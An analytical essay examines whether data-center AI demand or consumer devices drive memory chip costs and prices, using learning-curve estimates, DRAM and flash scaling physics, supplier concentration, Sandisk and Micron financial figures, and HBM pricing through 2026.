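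Learning rates for DRAM, estimated from quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. The average was lower than the 28% that many people in the industry quoted, which came from simple comparisons of price and output in the 1960s and 1970s.

At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year when cumulative output grows 45% a year (1.45^(−0.32) ≈ 0.89), but by only about 4% when it grows 15%. Flash bit shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 14% higher than a year earlier, according to Choi. If cumulative output grew at that rate and flash makers learned as quickly as DRAM makers did in the 1980s, volume alone would now be lowering their costs by about 4% a year.

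The formula also shows that volume can't explain the whole historical decline. To get Micron's 30% annual fall in cost from a 20% learning rate, cumulative output would have to triple every year. Only a new product can grow that fast, because it starts from zero. Suppose a factory makes the same number of a new chip every quarter. Cumulative output doubles twice in the first year, once in the second, and once in the third and fourth years combined. Costs therefore fall fastest just after a new generation enters production, and large orders in the first year or two reduce costs more than the same orders later. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a study of DRAM companies, also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life, though its estimates were lower overall because they allowed for firms making several products at once.

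Little of this experience carried over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable benefit in only two of the seven cases they tested: experience with 4-kilobit chips helped with 16-kilobit ones, and experience with 256-kilobit chips helped with 1-megabit ones. The billions of chips made for PCs in the past therefore do little to lower costs now. To keep lowering costs, consumer devices have to provide volume for each new generation.

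Companies also learned about three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one a competitor made, so a phone maker's orders mainly help the supplier that wins them.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices. They assumed that each company chose its output while taking its rivals' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. They also assumed that a 1% rise in price would reduce the quantity demanded by 1.8%. Together, these assumptions give

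marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

Marginal cost here means the cost of making one more unit, minus the future savings from the extra experience. Under the method, a company with 18% of the market would have a marginal cost equal to 90% of the price. This worked tolerably well when many companies competed and most had spare capacity, but it would fail badly today. Micron's 20.6% share of DRAM revenue implies a marginal cost of 89% of the price and a margin of about 11%, but its actual gross margin was 87%. Gross margin isn't exactly the same measure, and Micron's figure also includes flash, but neither difference could explain such a large gap. A learning curve fitted to memory prices from 2025 and 2026 would wrongly show production costs rising with experience.

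It is also hard to tell whether rising output or growing engineering knowledge lowered costs, because both increased over the same years. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate dropped only slightly, to 18%, but the estimate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to about 1%. They also cite a 1992 study by Harald Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after accounting for time and current output. A learning rate of around 20% is a fair summary of the evidence for that period, but applying it to three large makers in 2026 is a guess.

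### What a bit sold to a phone contributes

The learning curve doesn't depend on who buys the output. If phone chips and server chips come from the same process, engineers learn as much about that process from making either. Some steps don't benefit from this shared learning, since companies learn to stack HBM dies only by making HBM, and different products need different layouts. But a large order for phone memory should help a maker print DRAM cells for server memory more cheaply.

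For a rough estimate of this benefit, suppose data centers kept buying their 51% of DRAM bits, but the other 49% of orders disappeared and nobody replaced them. Cumulative output on a new process would then be only 51% of what it would otherwise have been at each date. At a learning rate of 20%, costs would be about 24% higher (0.51^(−0.32) ≈ 1.24). This estimate counts only learning, not the expense of designing the process, which the maker would have to recover from about half as many chips.

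A 24% increase in costs would be serious for a maker in an ordinary year. With a gross margin of 20%, cost is 80% of the price, so the increase would equal about 19% of the price. At Micron's recent margin of 87%, cost is only 13% of the price, and the same increase would equal about 3% of it. Consumer volume may therefore hold down costs considerably while having little effect on current prices. It would matter much more to buyers if margins fell.

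### How much consumers still buy

Sandisk's accounts are some of the best evidence that consumer devices remain a large market. The table below compares its latest results, reported by 박 (2026) in *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가 성장 견인*, with those from a year earlier (Sandisk, 2025) and half a year earlier (a later Sandisk earnings release).

| Sandisk revenue, $ million | A year earlier | Half a year earlier | Quarter to October 2, 2026 |
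|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1,387 | 3,663 | 5,830 |
| Data center | 269 | 1,467 | 4,800 |
| Consumer (products sold in shops) | 652 | 820 | 397 |
| Edge share of total | 60% | 62% | 53% |

Data centers accounted for most of Sandisk's growth in the latest quarter, but over the full year the edge segment added $4.44 billion in revenue, almost as much as the $4.53 billion added by data centers. Sandisk was still earning most of its revenue from device makers after a year in which its data center sales grew 18-fold.

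Revenue is a poor measure of learning, however, because engineers learn from making chips, regardless of their price. Sandisk's edge revenue was 4.2 times its level a year earlier. Across the flash industry, revenue grew roughly fivefold while bits grew 14%, so the average price per bit rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level. If Sandisk's edge prices rose as much as that average, the segment shipped slightly fewer bits than the year before. Enterprise SSDs probably raised the industry average, so edge prices may have risen less and edge bits may have grown somewhat. Sandisk told investors that the market for cheap devices was shrinking while the markets for cars and connected equipment grew strongly, 赵 reported. The "edge" label is therefore becoming a less accurate name for phones and PCs.

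The Chinese flash maker YMTC sells few server products, yet its share of bit shipments rose by nearly four percentage points in a year, to 16%, according to Choi. Because the whole market grew 14%, this gain implies that YMTC's shipments rose by about half and that it supplied roughly two-fifths of the world's growth in flash bits. A company can evidently still grow quickly in flash, and gain experience with each new generation, without selling much to data centers.

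Phones also created a mass market for LPDDR, a type of memory now used in servers, so cloud providers can buy memory that makers have already learned to produce in very large numbers. DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 3Q 2026* (2026) describes LPDDR as a major area of competition driven by AI demand and expects the next generation, LPDDR6, to enter production in the second half of 2026. If servers take a large share of LPDDR6 from the start, they will provide some of the early volume that once came almost entirely from phones.

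According to TrendForce's outlook for late 2026, reported by 蘇, AI chips are the main source of demand for GDDR7, the newest type of graphics memory. Some PC brands are considering a return to the older GDDR6 to save money, even though makers are phasing it out.

### Shrinking volume and server-first factories

The strongest objection is that phone and PC shipments are falling. 蘇 also reported that PC brands had reduced SSD capacity in their mainstream models, the reverse of the loop that operated in 2010.

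TrendForce expects enterprise SSD demand for flash to grow by more than 80% in bits in 2026, while total flash shipments in the third quarter were only 14% higher than a year earlier. These growth rates imply that all other uses combined shrank if enterprise SSDs took more than about 18% of flash bits in 2025. Their share was very likely higher, given that Sandisk puts data centers at nearly half of the industry today. The comparison is rough because it sets a full-year demand forecast against one quarter's shipments.

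This makes YMTC's success weaker support for the consumer argument. If non-server flash is shrinking while YMTC grows by half, YMTC must be taking customers that other makers have lost or given up. Because companies learn mostly from their own output, phones and PCs may now be helping to lower YMTC's costs while data centers do the same for its rivals. Consumer volume would then still support falling costs, but mainly at a company that sells little flash for servers.

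A shortage also weakens the link between consumer orders and total output. When factories have spare capacity, an order from a phone maker increases the number of chips produced, and therefore learning. When factories are full, as DRAM factories were through 2026, a cloud provider would take most of the chips that the phone maker gave up, so total output and learning would hardly change. The estimate that costs would rise 24% without consumers therefore applies only if nobody else wants the capacity, which is far from true in the current market.

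Learning also depends on more than volume. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, costs fall because companies deliberately work to find and remove the causes of defects, and some of the resulting knowledge is lost when a process moves to a different factory. A maker with plenty of money for engineers might therefore learn faster even with fewer wafers. Memory makers currently earn more than enough profit to pay for this work, though much of that profit comes from phone and PC makers too.

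New capacity is the remaining problem. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are concentrating their expansion on DRAM factories and HBM packaging, according to DIGITIMES, while existing DRAM lines keep moving toward server products. In flash, Sandisk has committed about half of its supply for fiscal 2027 and two-thirds for 2028 under multi-year contracts, which large cloud providers have been especially keen to sign. Apple used the same kind of commitment in 2005 to secure enough flash for music players. Phone makers could still benefit from the new DRAM factories, because experience making server memory should lower the cost of phone memory made on the same process, but they would have to wait for prices to fall too.

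## The case that buyers set prices while engineering and supply set costs

On this third view, data centers are the reason memory is expensive today, but they have little to do with how fast it becomes cheaper to make. A cloud provider can outbid a phone maker for a wafer, but the wafer holds the same number of bits whoever buys it. How fast production costs fall depends on the physics of the memory cell, on factory capacity, and on the few companies that decide how much capacity to build.

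If buyers set prices while engineering and supply set costs, makers' accounts for the past year should show that prices rose several-fold and cost per bit fell gradually. Sandisk's accounts fit that pattern, though its costs fell more slowly than engineering progress alone would suggest. DRAM makers publish too little data to test this as well.

### Why DRAM cells are hard to shrink

To read a DRAM cell, the chip connects the cell's capacitor to a long wire, the bit line, and an amplifier detects the small change in the wire's voltage:

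signal = (V / 2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_line)

V is the supply voltage, and the two C terms are the capacitances (charge held per volt) of the cell and the line. If V is 1.1 volts and the line has five times the cell's capacitance, the signal is about 92 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance cuts the signal to 50 millivolts, which is harder to tell from noise. A smaller charge also leaks away sooner, so the chip has to rewrite the cell more often. Engineers therefore try to keep the cell's capacitance nearly constant while they shrink everything around it.

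Capacitance grows with the area of the capacitor's plates and falls with the thickness of the insulator between them. The insulator is already so thin that thinning it further lets charge escape. Makers instead get the area from the wall of a tall, narrow cylinder, which measures π × diameter × height. To fit four times as many cells into the same space, they have to halve the diameter and double the height to keep the same wall area, which makes the cylinder four times as tall relative to its width. Such cylinders are slow to etch and tend to lean into their neighbors. Finer patterns also need more processing steps, which raise the cost of the wafer and cancel part of the gain from fitting more cells on it.

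Progress has slowed accordingly. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years. The latest quadrupling began with the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 and will take over ten years. Flash capacity still doubles every three years. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

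| | Time to quadruple | Growth per year | Fall in cost per bit per year, if wafer cost, die size and yield stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, earlier steps | 3–6 years | 26–59% | 21–37% |
| DRAM since 2014 | Over 10 years | Under 15% | Under 13% |
| Flash | About 6 years | 26% | 21% |

The DRAM rows agree fairly well with Flamm's estimates of how fast Micron's costs fell before 2012 and in 2015–2017. The rows are only a rough guide to costs, because a maker can also raise a die's capacity by making the die larger, which doesn't lower the cost per bit.

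The DRAM slowdown began when phones and PCs were the main source of demand and continued as data centers took their place. Neither group of buyers could avoid the limits set by the capacitor in each memory cell.

Prices can also fall faster than density improves. Ma and Patterson found that the price of a gigabyte of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. The slower growth in die capacity can't explain a fall that fast by itself. Falling margins are a likely reason for the difference. If so, margins moved prices in the opposite direction from 2026, and by less.

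### How flash gains by adding layers

A flash cell traps charge in an insulated film and needs no separate capacitor, so makers can stack cells on top of one another within a single die. They cover the wafer with alternating layers of material, etch narrow holes down through the whole stack, and line the holes with the film that holds the charge. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses one of the control layers. Because one pattern of holes serves every layer, adding layers brings more bits without repeating the most expensive patterning for each of them:

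bits per area = holes per area × layers × bits per cell

Going from 200 to 300 layers yields 50% more bits from each wafer. If the taller stack makes a wafer 20% more expensive to process, cost per bit falls by 20% (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). If it makes the wafer 40% more expensive, cost per bit falls by only 7%. Deeper holes take longer to etch and are harder to keep straight, so each additional layer tends to save less than the one before.

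HBM is also stacked, but from finished dies. Each die takes up its own area of wafer, so stacking puts more memory beside a processor without making each bit cheaper. Building DRAM cells in layers, as in flash, is difficult because each layer needs room for its capacitors.

New generations of flash don't always bring a large saving per bit. Sandisk's current generation, BiCS 8, has its control circuits on a separate wafer that is bonded to the memory cells. Zhao reported that BiCS 9 keeps the same array of cells and adds newer circuits, mainly to move data faster, while BiCS 10 brings a denser array with a 2-terabit die. AI data centers want faster flash, and Sandisk is devoting one generation largely to speed, so customers have some influence over which improvements come first, though their demand doesn't make holes easier to etch.

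### How a few sellers limit output

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that large have less reason to expand than small ones, because their extra output lowers the price of everything else they sell.

Suppose that adding 1% to the world's supply lowers the price by 2%. If a maker with 40% of the market produces 5% more chips, world supply rises 2%, the price falls 4%, and the maker's revenue grows only 0.8% (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008). It also has to pay for the extra chips and the factory. If a maker with 5% of the market produces 5% more, the price falls only 0.5% and its revenue grows 4.5%. The large maker could therefore decide that expanding isn't worthwhile, without any agreement with its rivals.

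The Chinese maker CXMT has behaved more like the small company. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, according to Counterpoint figures in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). Since the whole market grew nearly fivefold, CXMT's revenue must have grown roughly eightfold. But its share fell by one percentage point in the latest quarter, and its product mix could explain part of the yearly gain.

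Sandisk has been unusually open about managing supply. In the spring of 2025, before the worst of the shortage, Goeckeler told investors that the company had acted "to reduce supply to match demand" and had begun raising prices, according to Blocks and Files' *Sandisk slides into loss after split from Western Digital*. He said investment, supply and pricing would all remain focused on maximizing returns. Sandisk had good reason for caution because its gross profit that quarter didn't cover its ordinary operating expenses.

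By November 2025 Sandisk was planning capacity on the assumption that demand for bits would grow by a mid-to-high-teens percentage each year, according to StatementDog's *Sandisk Corp (SNDK) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. It now estimates that data centers' demand for flash bits more than doubled in 2026, according to 金融界's *闪迪(SNDK.US)Q1营收同比激增378%至110亿美元* (2026). A forecasting mistake could therefore account for much of the flash shortage. Shipment figures can't distinguish such a mistake from deliberate restraint, and Sandisk's statements show some of both.

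DRAM makers have also changed what they produce. They assigned most of the capacity added in the second quarter of 2026 to servers, and total bit shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). HBM production was also shrinking the supply of conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). Counterpoint doesn't expect most of the major new factories to start production before 2028, 凤凰网 reported, so for now the makers' choice of products largely determines which buyers go short.

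Supply decisions affect prices as well as costs, which complicates the third view. Data centers' bids would have raised prices much less if makers had built more factories in 2023 and 2024. More accurately, buyers and makers set prices together, while buyers have much less influence over costs.

### How much of the revenue growth was price

Choi's annual figures for flash, a revenue increase of around 400% on 14% more bits, imply that the average price rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level. Revenue is price times bits, so taking logarithms splits its growth into a sum of the two contributions. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 1.14 is 0.13, so extra bits account for about 8% of the growth in revenue and higher prices for 92%. Because "around 400%" is rounded, the price multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 4.6, but the conclusion would be the same.

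Individual makers' results varied more. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the second. Sandisk's row is calculated from its statement that about 60% of its 23% revenue growth came from volume.

| Flash maker | Average price | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Up by a high-teens percentage | Up by low single digits |
| SK hynix | Up by a little over 20% | About flat |
| Kioxia | Up by about 25% | Up by a low-teens percentage |
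| Micron (June–August) | Up by about 30% | Up by about 10% |
| Sandisk | Up by 8–9% | Up by 13–14% |

Choi concluded that selling more enterprise SSDs was worth more to makers than producing more wafers. Sandisk fits this explanation poorly, because its data center revenue grew 61% that quarter but its average price rose the least. Multi-year contracts may have held its prices down. Choi also wrote that every major supplier raised its average price by at least 10%, which is consistent with Sandisk's results only if the "about 60%" figure was rounded generously.

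Sandisk's filing for the quarter ended April 3, 2026, reports year-over-year growth by type of customer.

| Sandisk customers | Price per gigabyte | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | +186% | +160% |
| Edge (device makers) | +343% | −10% |
| Consumer (shops) | +139% | −40% |
| All | +248% | Flat |

The price per gigabyte rose to 4.4 times its earlier level for device makers and 2.4 times for shops. Manufacturing costs can't explain this difference, because data centers, device makers and shops all buy products built from the same kind of flash. The difference came from the market and the mix of products. Data centers' orders created the shortage, but device makers faced the steepest increase, perhaps because they had been paying less to begin with or because Sandisk had different contracts with them.

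The DRAM figures need more care because it is unclear what period the growth in shipments covers. Counterpoint reported that revenue rose 369% year over year in the third quarter of 2026 and that bit shipments grew about 4%. 凤凰网 gave the 4% without a period, next to the annual revenue growth, so a reader could take it as annual too. Le Monde Informatique described it as growth during the quarter.

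TrendForce's quarterly figures can be used to check how much this matters. Revenue for the third quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 is calculated backward from reported growth rates.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Evidence on price and bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 41.4 | | |
| Q4 2025 | 53.6 | 29% | Samsung's price up about 40%, its bits up by low single digits |
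| Q1 2026 | 97.0 | 81% | TrendForce forecast average prices up 80–85% |
| Q2 2026 | 154.7 | 60% | Bits grew "only modestly" |
| Q3 2026 | 192.6 | 24.5% | Bits up about 4%, if the figure is quarterly |

Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 grew almost exactly as much as TrendForce had expected prices to rise, so bit shipments were probably about flat. Adding small increases in the other three quarters gives annual bit growth of perhaps 5–12%. The quarterly estimate is better, and it implies average prices rose about 20% in the third quarter alone (1.245 / 1.04 ≈ 1.20).

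Over the full year, the average price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level if bits grew 4% (4.69 / 1.04), or 4.2 times if they grew 12%, so the choice of growth rate makes little difference. A gigabit that sold for $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026 therefore sold for about $0.42–0.45 a year earlier. The DRAM and flash markets have different makers, factories and physics, yet their average prices rose by nearly the same multiple. A common surge in demand explains this more easily than two separate engineering problems would.

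Within DRAM, prices rose most for the older, simpler products. Le Monde Informatique reported that DDR revenue grew 500% from a year earlier and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%, while HBM revenue only about doubled. Unless makers shipped over 20% more bits of DDR, its price rose at least fivefold. Evertiq reported that SK hynix's average price rose less than its rivals' in the second quarter because it sold the largest proportion of HBM, the hardest kind of DRAM to make.

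Counterpoint attributes the demand for ordinary DRAM to AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, because these systems need more general-purpose processors. AI data centers used to have four graphics processors for each general-purpose one and now have two. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks also hold 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each general-purpose processor, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. This sudden jump in demand made DDR expensive, even though it was no harder to make than before.

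### Sandisk's cost per bit

Sandisk's revenue rose from $2.31 billion in the quarter that ended on October 3, 2025, to $11.03 billion a year later. 金融界 reports that Sandisk's gross margin rose over the same period from 29.8% to 85.0% under standard American accounting rules (GAAP), and from 29.9% to 85.1% on the company's adjusted basis, which leaves out items such as employees' stock compensation.

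Sandisk's revenue nearly quintupled while its total production cost rose only 2%. Subtracting GAAP gross profit from revenue gives a production cost of $1,621 million in the earlier quarter and $1,653 million in the later one. The adjusted figures give almost the same result, as long as they are used for both years.

Calculating the change in cost per bit also requires the growth in bits, which has to be worked out from several quarters' figures. The January 2026 row below comes from subtracting the other quarters from nine-month totals.

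| Quarter ending | Revenue, $ million | Production cost, $ million | Gross margin | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | 1,695 | 1,313 | 22.5% | |
| June 27, 2025 | 1,901 | 1,403 | 26.2% | |
| October 3, 2025 | 2,308 | 1,621 | 29.8% | Up about 15% on the quarter |
| January 2, 2026 | 3,025 | 1,484 | 50.9% | |
| April 3, 2026 | 5,950 | 1,288 | 78.4% | Flat on the year |
| July 3, 2026 | 8,965 | 1,383 | 84.6% | A third of revenue growth |
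| October 2, 2026 | 11,031 | 1,653 | 85.0% | About 60% of revenue growth |

Sandisk shipped about as many bits in the quarter to April 2026 as in the quarter to March 2025, so an index of its bit shipments can start at 100 in either quarter. Sandisk's *Form 8-K* (2026) attributes a third of the 51% revenue growth in the quarter after April 2026 to volume, which means 15–17% more bits. Shipments grew another 13–14% the following quarter, bringing the index to about 130–133 by October 2026.

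The October 2025 estimate adds two quarters of bit growth to the March 2025 figure. Bits grew about 15% in the quarter to October, according to GMT8 Press' *Sandisk* (2025). Growth in the quarter to June is missing, but revenue rose 12% and Sandisk was raising prices, so bits probably grew by between 0 and 12%. If cost per bit was steady that quarter, the change in margin implies that prices rose about 5% and bits grew about 7%. That puts October 2025 at about 123 on the index, with a possible range of 115–129.

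Sandisk therefore shipped about 7% more bits than a year earlier (range 1–16%). Its total cost rose 2%, so its cost per bit fell about 5% (range from a 12% decrease to a 1% increase). Its average price rose about 4.5-fold.

The earlier quarter also had 14 weeks instead of 13. Sandisk's bits per week grew about 15%, close to the 14% that Choi reported for the whole industry and within Sandisk's planned range. The extra week should have little effect on cost per bit because it added both costs and bits.

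Sandisk reported that its price per gigabyte rose 248% between the quarters ending in March 2025 and April 2026, each 13 weeks long, while bit shipments stayed flat. Production cost fell from $1,313 million to $1,288 million over the same period, so cost per gigabyte fell 2–3%.

These results support the claim that prices and costs have diverged, but they don't show rapid engineering progress. Doubling die capacity every three years at constant wafer cost would cut cost per bit by 21% a year, and Sandisk achieved perhaps a quarter of that. It still ships older dies alongside new ones, and wafers with more layers cost more to process.

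Accounting cost also includes more than flash. Enterprise SSDs usually contain some DRAM, which Sandisk has to buy from other companies at the new prices. In March 2026, Sandisk signed a multi-year supply agreement with the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya that commits it to yearly volumes at a price that changes every quarter. By the figures above, Sandisk's cost per bit rose about 5% in the latest quarter, as its data center sales jumped. A larger share of SSDs in its sales and expensive DRAM would explain that better than a sudden problem in the flash factories, although Sandisk didn't publish a breakdown.

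If so, data centers do affect costs. The DRAM shortage they caused has made flash drives more expensive to build, even though Sandisk still makes flash the same way. How fully factories are used can also affect costs. When Sandisk cut output in early 2025, it probably had to spread some fixed costs over fewer bits, which would make the later fall in cost look larger than it was.

### The missing figures for DRAM

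The same calculation fails at the last step for a DRAM maker. Micron is the best candidate, since Samsung and SK hynix make many products and don't report a gross margin for DRAM alone. TrendForce put Micron's DRAM revenue at $12.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $39.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Applying the company's gross margins of 56.8% and 87% gives a production cost of about $5.2 billion in both quarters.

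If that were accurate, Micron's cost per bit would have fallen by roughly as much as its bit shipments grew. But the margins cover flash as well as DRAM, and Micron's fiscal quarters end about a month before TrendForce's. When prices nearly double in a quarter, as they did in early 2026, a one-month mismatch makes the comparison unreliable. The comparison also lacks Micron's DRAM bit growth over the period. The result agrees with Sandisk's but adds little independent support.

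TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) also suggests that DRAM follows the same pattern. It describes average selling prices rising in every product category while per-bit costs continue to fall, and it attributes the doubling of its revenue forecast entirely to pricing power. It projects $1.6 trillion in operating income on about $2 trillion of DRAM revenue for 2026–2028, an operating margin of 80%. That April forecast now looks low, because by November TrendForce's figures implied about $1.8 trillion in DRAM revenue for 2026 and 2027 alone. TechInsights' public summary doesn't give the rate at which costs are falling, which is the most important number for this argument.

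### Whether today's profits pay for tomorrow's technology

Defenders of the data center view can reasonably reply that data centers now supply much of the money for engineers and factories. Even if buyers can't change the physics of a capacitor, their payments could help manufacturers work around its limits sooner. By this argument, high prices today would lead to lower costs in a few years.

Sandisk's research budget offers only weak support so far. These figures are for fiscal years, which end around the beginning of July.

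| Sandisk, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6,663 | 7,355 | 20,248 |
| Gross profit | 1,072 | 2,212 | 14,472 |
| Research and development | 1,061 | 1,132 | 1,328 |
| Research as share of revenue | 16% | 15% | 7% |

Sandisk's gross profit rose by $12.3 billion in fiscal 2026, while its research spending rose by $196 million, less than 2% as much. Much of the increase in research spending went to pay. In the first nine months of the year, research spending grew by $133 million, of which Sandisk attributed $88 million to compensation and benefits, including performance-related pay and new staff, and $15 million to stock compensation. Spending on research projects rose by $19 million.

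Sandisk spent $4.5 billion buying back shares in fiscal 2026, over three times its research budget. It has promised to return all the cash left after investing in the business to shareholders.

Sandisk's capital spending was also small, at 3.4% of revenue in the latest quarter, although 赵 reported that the company expects it to rise during the year. That percentage is a poor guide to investment in flash factories, because Sandisk makes its flash in joint ventures with Kioxia. Sandisk itself owned only $674 million of property and equipment in July 2026.

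The reply looks stronger for the industry as a whole. TrendForce expects flash makers to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, which is small beside that year's forecast revenue. But in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the price increase, their revenue was about $20 billion, or $80 billion a year, and the same investment would have taken 37% of it. Makers could hardly have sustained that for long at the old prices.

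Some of the profit from flash is also helping a DRAM maker. In April 2026 Sandisk paid $972 million for newly issued shares in Nanya, alongside its agreement to buy Nanya's DRAM. Nanya could spend that money on production, and the amount was about three-quarters of what Sandisk spends on its own research in a year.

Profits also protect research from cuts. Sandisk spent almost all of its gross profit on research in fiscal 2024 and about half in 2025. It kept spending through those lean years, which suggests that research doesn't depend closely on current prices, but a longer slump might have forced it to stop some projects. Today's margins remove that danger for a while, though this is a smaller benefit than paying for much faster progress would be.

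Better data could settle the argument. The most useful figure would be the cost of making one unchanged product, such as a 16-gigabit DDR5 die, over several years, at constant exchange rates and excluding purchased parts. Makers would also need to report spending on new capacity separately from spending on newer processes, because a second factory of the same kind adds bits without necessarily making each one much cheaper. If profits are speeding up technology, DRAM cost per bit should begin to fall faster than about 13% a year toward the end of the decade, and fastest at the companies that reinvested the most. If it keeps falling at the old pace after several years of record profits, the higher prices buyers paid during the shortage will have produced little extra engineering progress.

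## Why high-bandwidth memory became more expensive

Data centers buy practically all HBM, so it is a fairly clean test of how their demand affects memory. Orders for PCs and phones once lowered memory costs, but growing orders from AI companies have not made HBM cheaper in the same way. HBM has become much faster, while its price per bit rose from 2023 to 2025, slipped in early 2026 and will probably about double in 2027. HBM is hard to build, but the expected doubling has more to do with the price of ordinary DRAM.

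HBM was first used in a consumer product. AMD began developing it in 2008 because graphics memory was using too much power and space. SK hynix made the first chip in 2013, and AMD put it on graphics cards two years later. Graphics cards mostly went back to GDDR, and AI chips became the main market for HBM.

### How makers build a stack

A memory chip can deliver more data per second through faster connections or more of them. HBM's first generation used more connections. Each ran at only 1 gigabit per second, but a stack had 1,024 of them, 16 times as many as a PC module has. HBM's connections are also short, so they use little power for each bit they move. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, an HBM4 stack delivers 41 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per watt, compared with 4 for a DDR5 module.

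To build a stack, the manufacturer etches narrow holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It grinds the dies thin, stacks 4 to 16 of them, and joins the vias with tiny solder bumps. A base die at the bottom passes signals between the stack and the processor. An ordinary circuit board can't hold a thousand or more wires so close together, so the stack and the processor usually sit side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with much finer wiring. The stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor, which limits their number. Nvidia's V100 had four, and its latest chip, Rubin, has eight.

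A stack works only if all its dies work and all its joints hold. If each die has a probability p of surviving assembly, then for n dies

stack yield = p^n

If each die has a 99% chance of working after assembly, 92% of 8-die stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks. At 98% per die, the figures are 85%, 78% and 72%. Makers test the dies before stacking them, but assembly can damage a good die, and one failure near the end can waste all the others in the stack. Taller stacks therefore cost more per working bit, even when the dies are no harder to make.

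High-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies hold fewer bits for their size than ordinary DRAM dies because vias and extra input and output circuits take up room. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) attributes HBM4's higher production cost to larger dies and to some makers' use of a more advanced base die. SK hynix, for instance, made its own base dies through HBM3E but uses the chip manufacturer TSMC's process for HBM4.

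HBM takes more wafer area per working bit because its dies are larger and some stacks fail. For example, if an HBM die holds half as many bits per square millimeter as a DDR5 die, and a quarter of the HBM dies end up in failed stacks, a working bit of HBM takes 2 / 0.75 ≈ 2.7 times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5.

### Sixteen times the bandwidth since 2013

The table gives the highest figures Ma and Patterson list for each generation. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

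| Generation | Year | Connections | Gigabits per second, each | GB/s per stack | Largest stack, GB | GB/s per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 38 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 | 19 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 | 34 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 | 26 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 | 32 |

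Bandwidth per stack grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. Nearly all the growth up to HBM3E came from faster connections. HBM4 doubled the number of connections, which allowed its standard to set a lower speed for each one and still raise total bandwidth. Makers have since well exceeded the standard's speed. According to 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026), Samsung says its HBM4 runs steadily at 11.7 gigabits per second per connection. At that speed, a stack delivers about 3,000 GB/s.

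Capacity also grew 16-fold, so the largest possible HBM4 stack has no more bandwidth per gigabyte than the first HBM stack had. The shorter stacks that makers mostly sell have more bandwidth per gigabyte, because all the dies in a stack share the same external connections, so adding dies increases capacity but not bandwidth.

### What the price series measures

Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte and its price per GB/s of bandwidth each rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. From 2022 to 2025, DDR4's price per gigabyte fell 46% and its price per GB/s fell 55%. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM prices to the growing difficulty of making and packaging it as stacks get taller and dies get denser.

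The HBM prices come from a 2024 report by Citi analysts, so the 2025 figure was presumably a forecast. The DDR4 prices come from McCallum's list of retail offers, which the paper reprints as an appendix. Two offers from the online shop Newegg are enough to reproduce both DDR4 results. In January 2022, 32 gigabytes of DDR4 at 2,666 million transfers per second cost $92.99. In April 2025, 32 gigabytes at 3,200 million transfers per second cost $49.99. The second price is 0.54 times the first, and dividing that by the 1.2-fold gain in speed gives 0.45.

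The size of the drop in DDR4 prices depends heavily on the starting date. In December 2022, which is closer to the start of the HBM series, 32 gigabytes of DDR4 cost $68.99. The price fell 28% from then, compared with 46% from the earlier starting date. DDR4 was also an aging product sold at retail, while HBM buyers were moving to new generations under private contracts. Even with these problems, the data support the conclusion that HBM prices rose while DDR4 prices fell, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

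Both series end before the surge of 2026. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). Ma and Patterson mention the surge but expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run.

In the second quarter of 2026, however, HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, while conventional DRAM prices soared, according to Counterpoint figures in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Existing HBM3E had become cheaper, and HBM4 was late.

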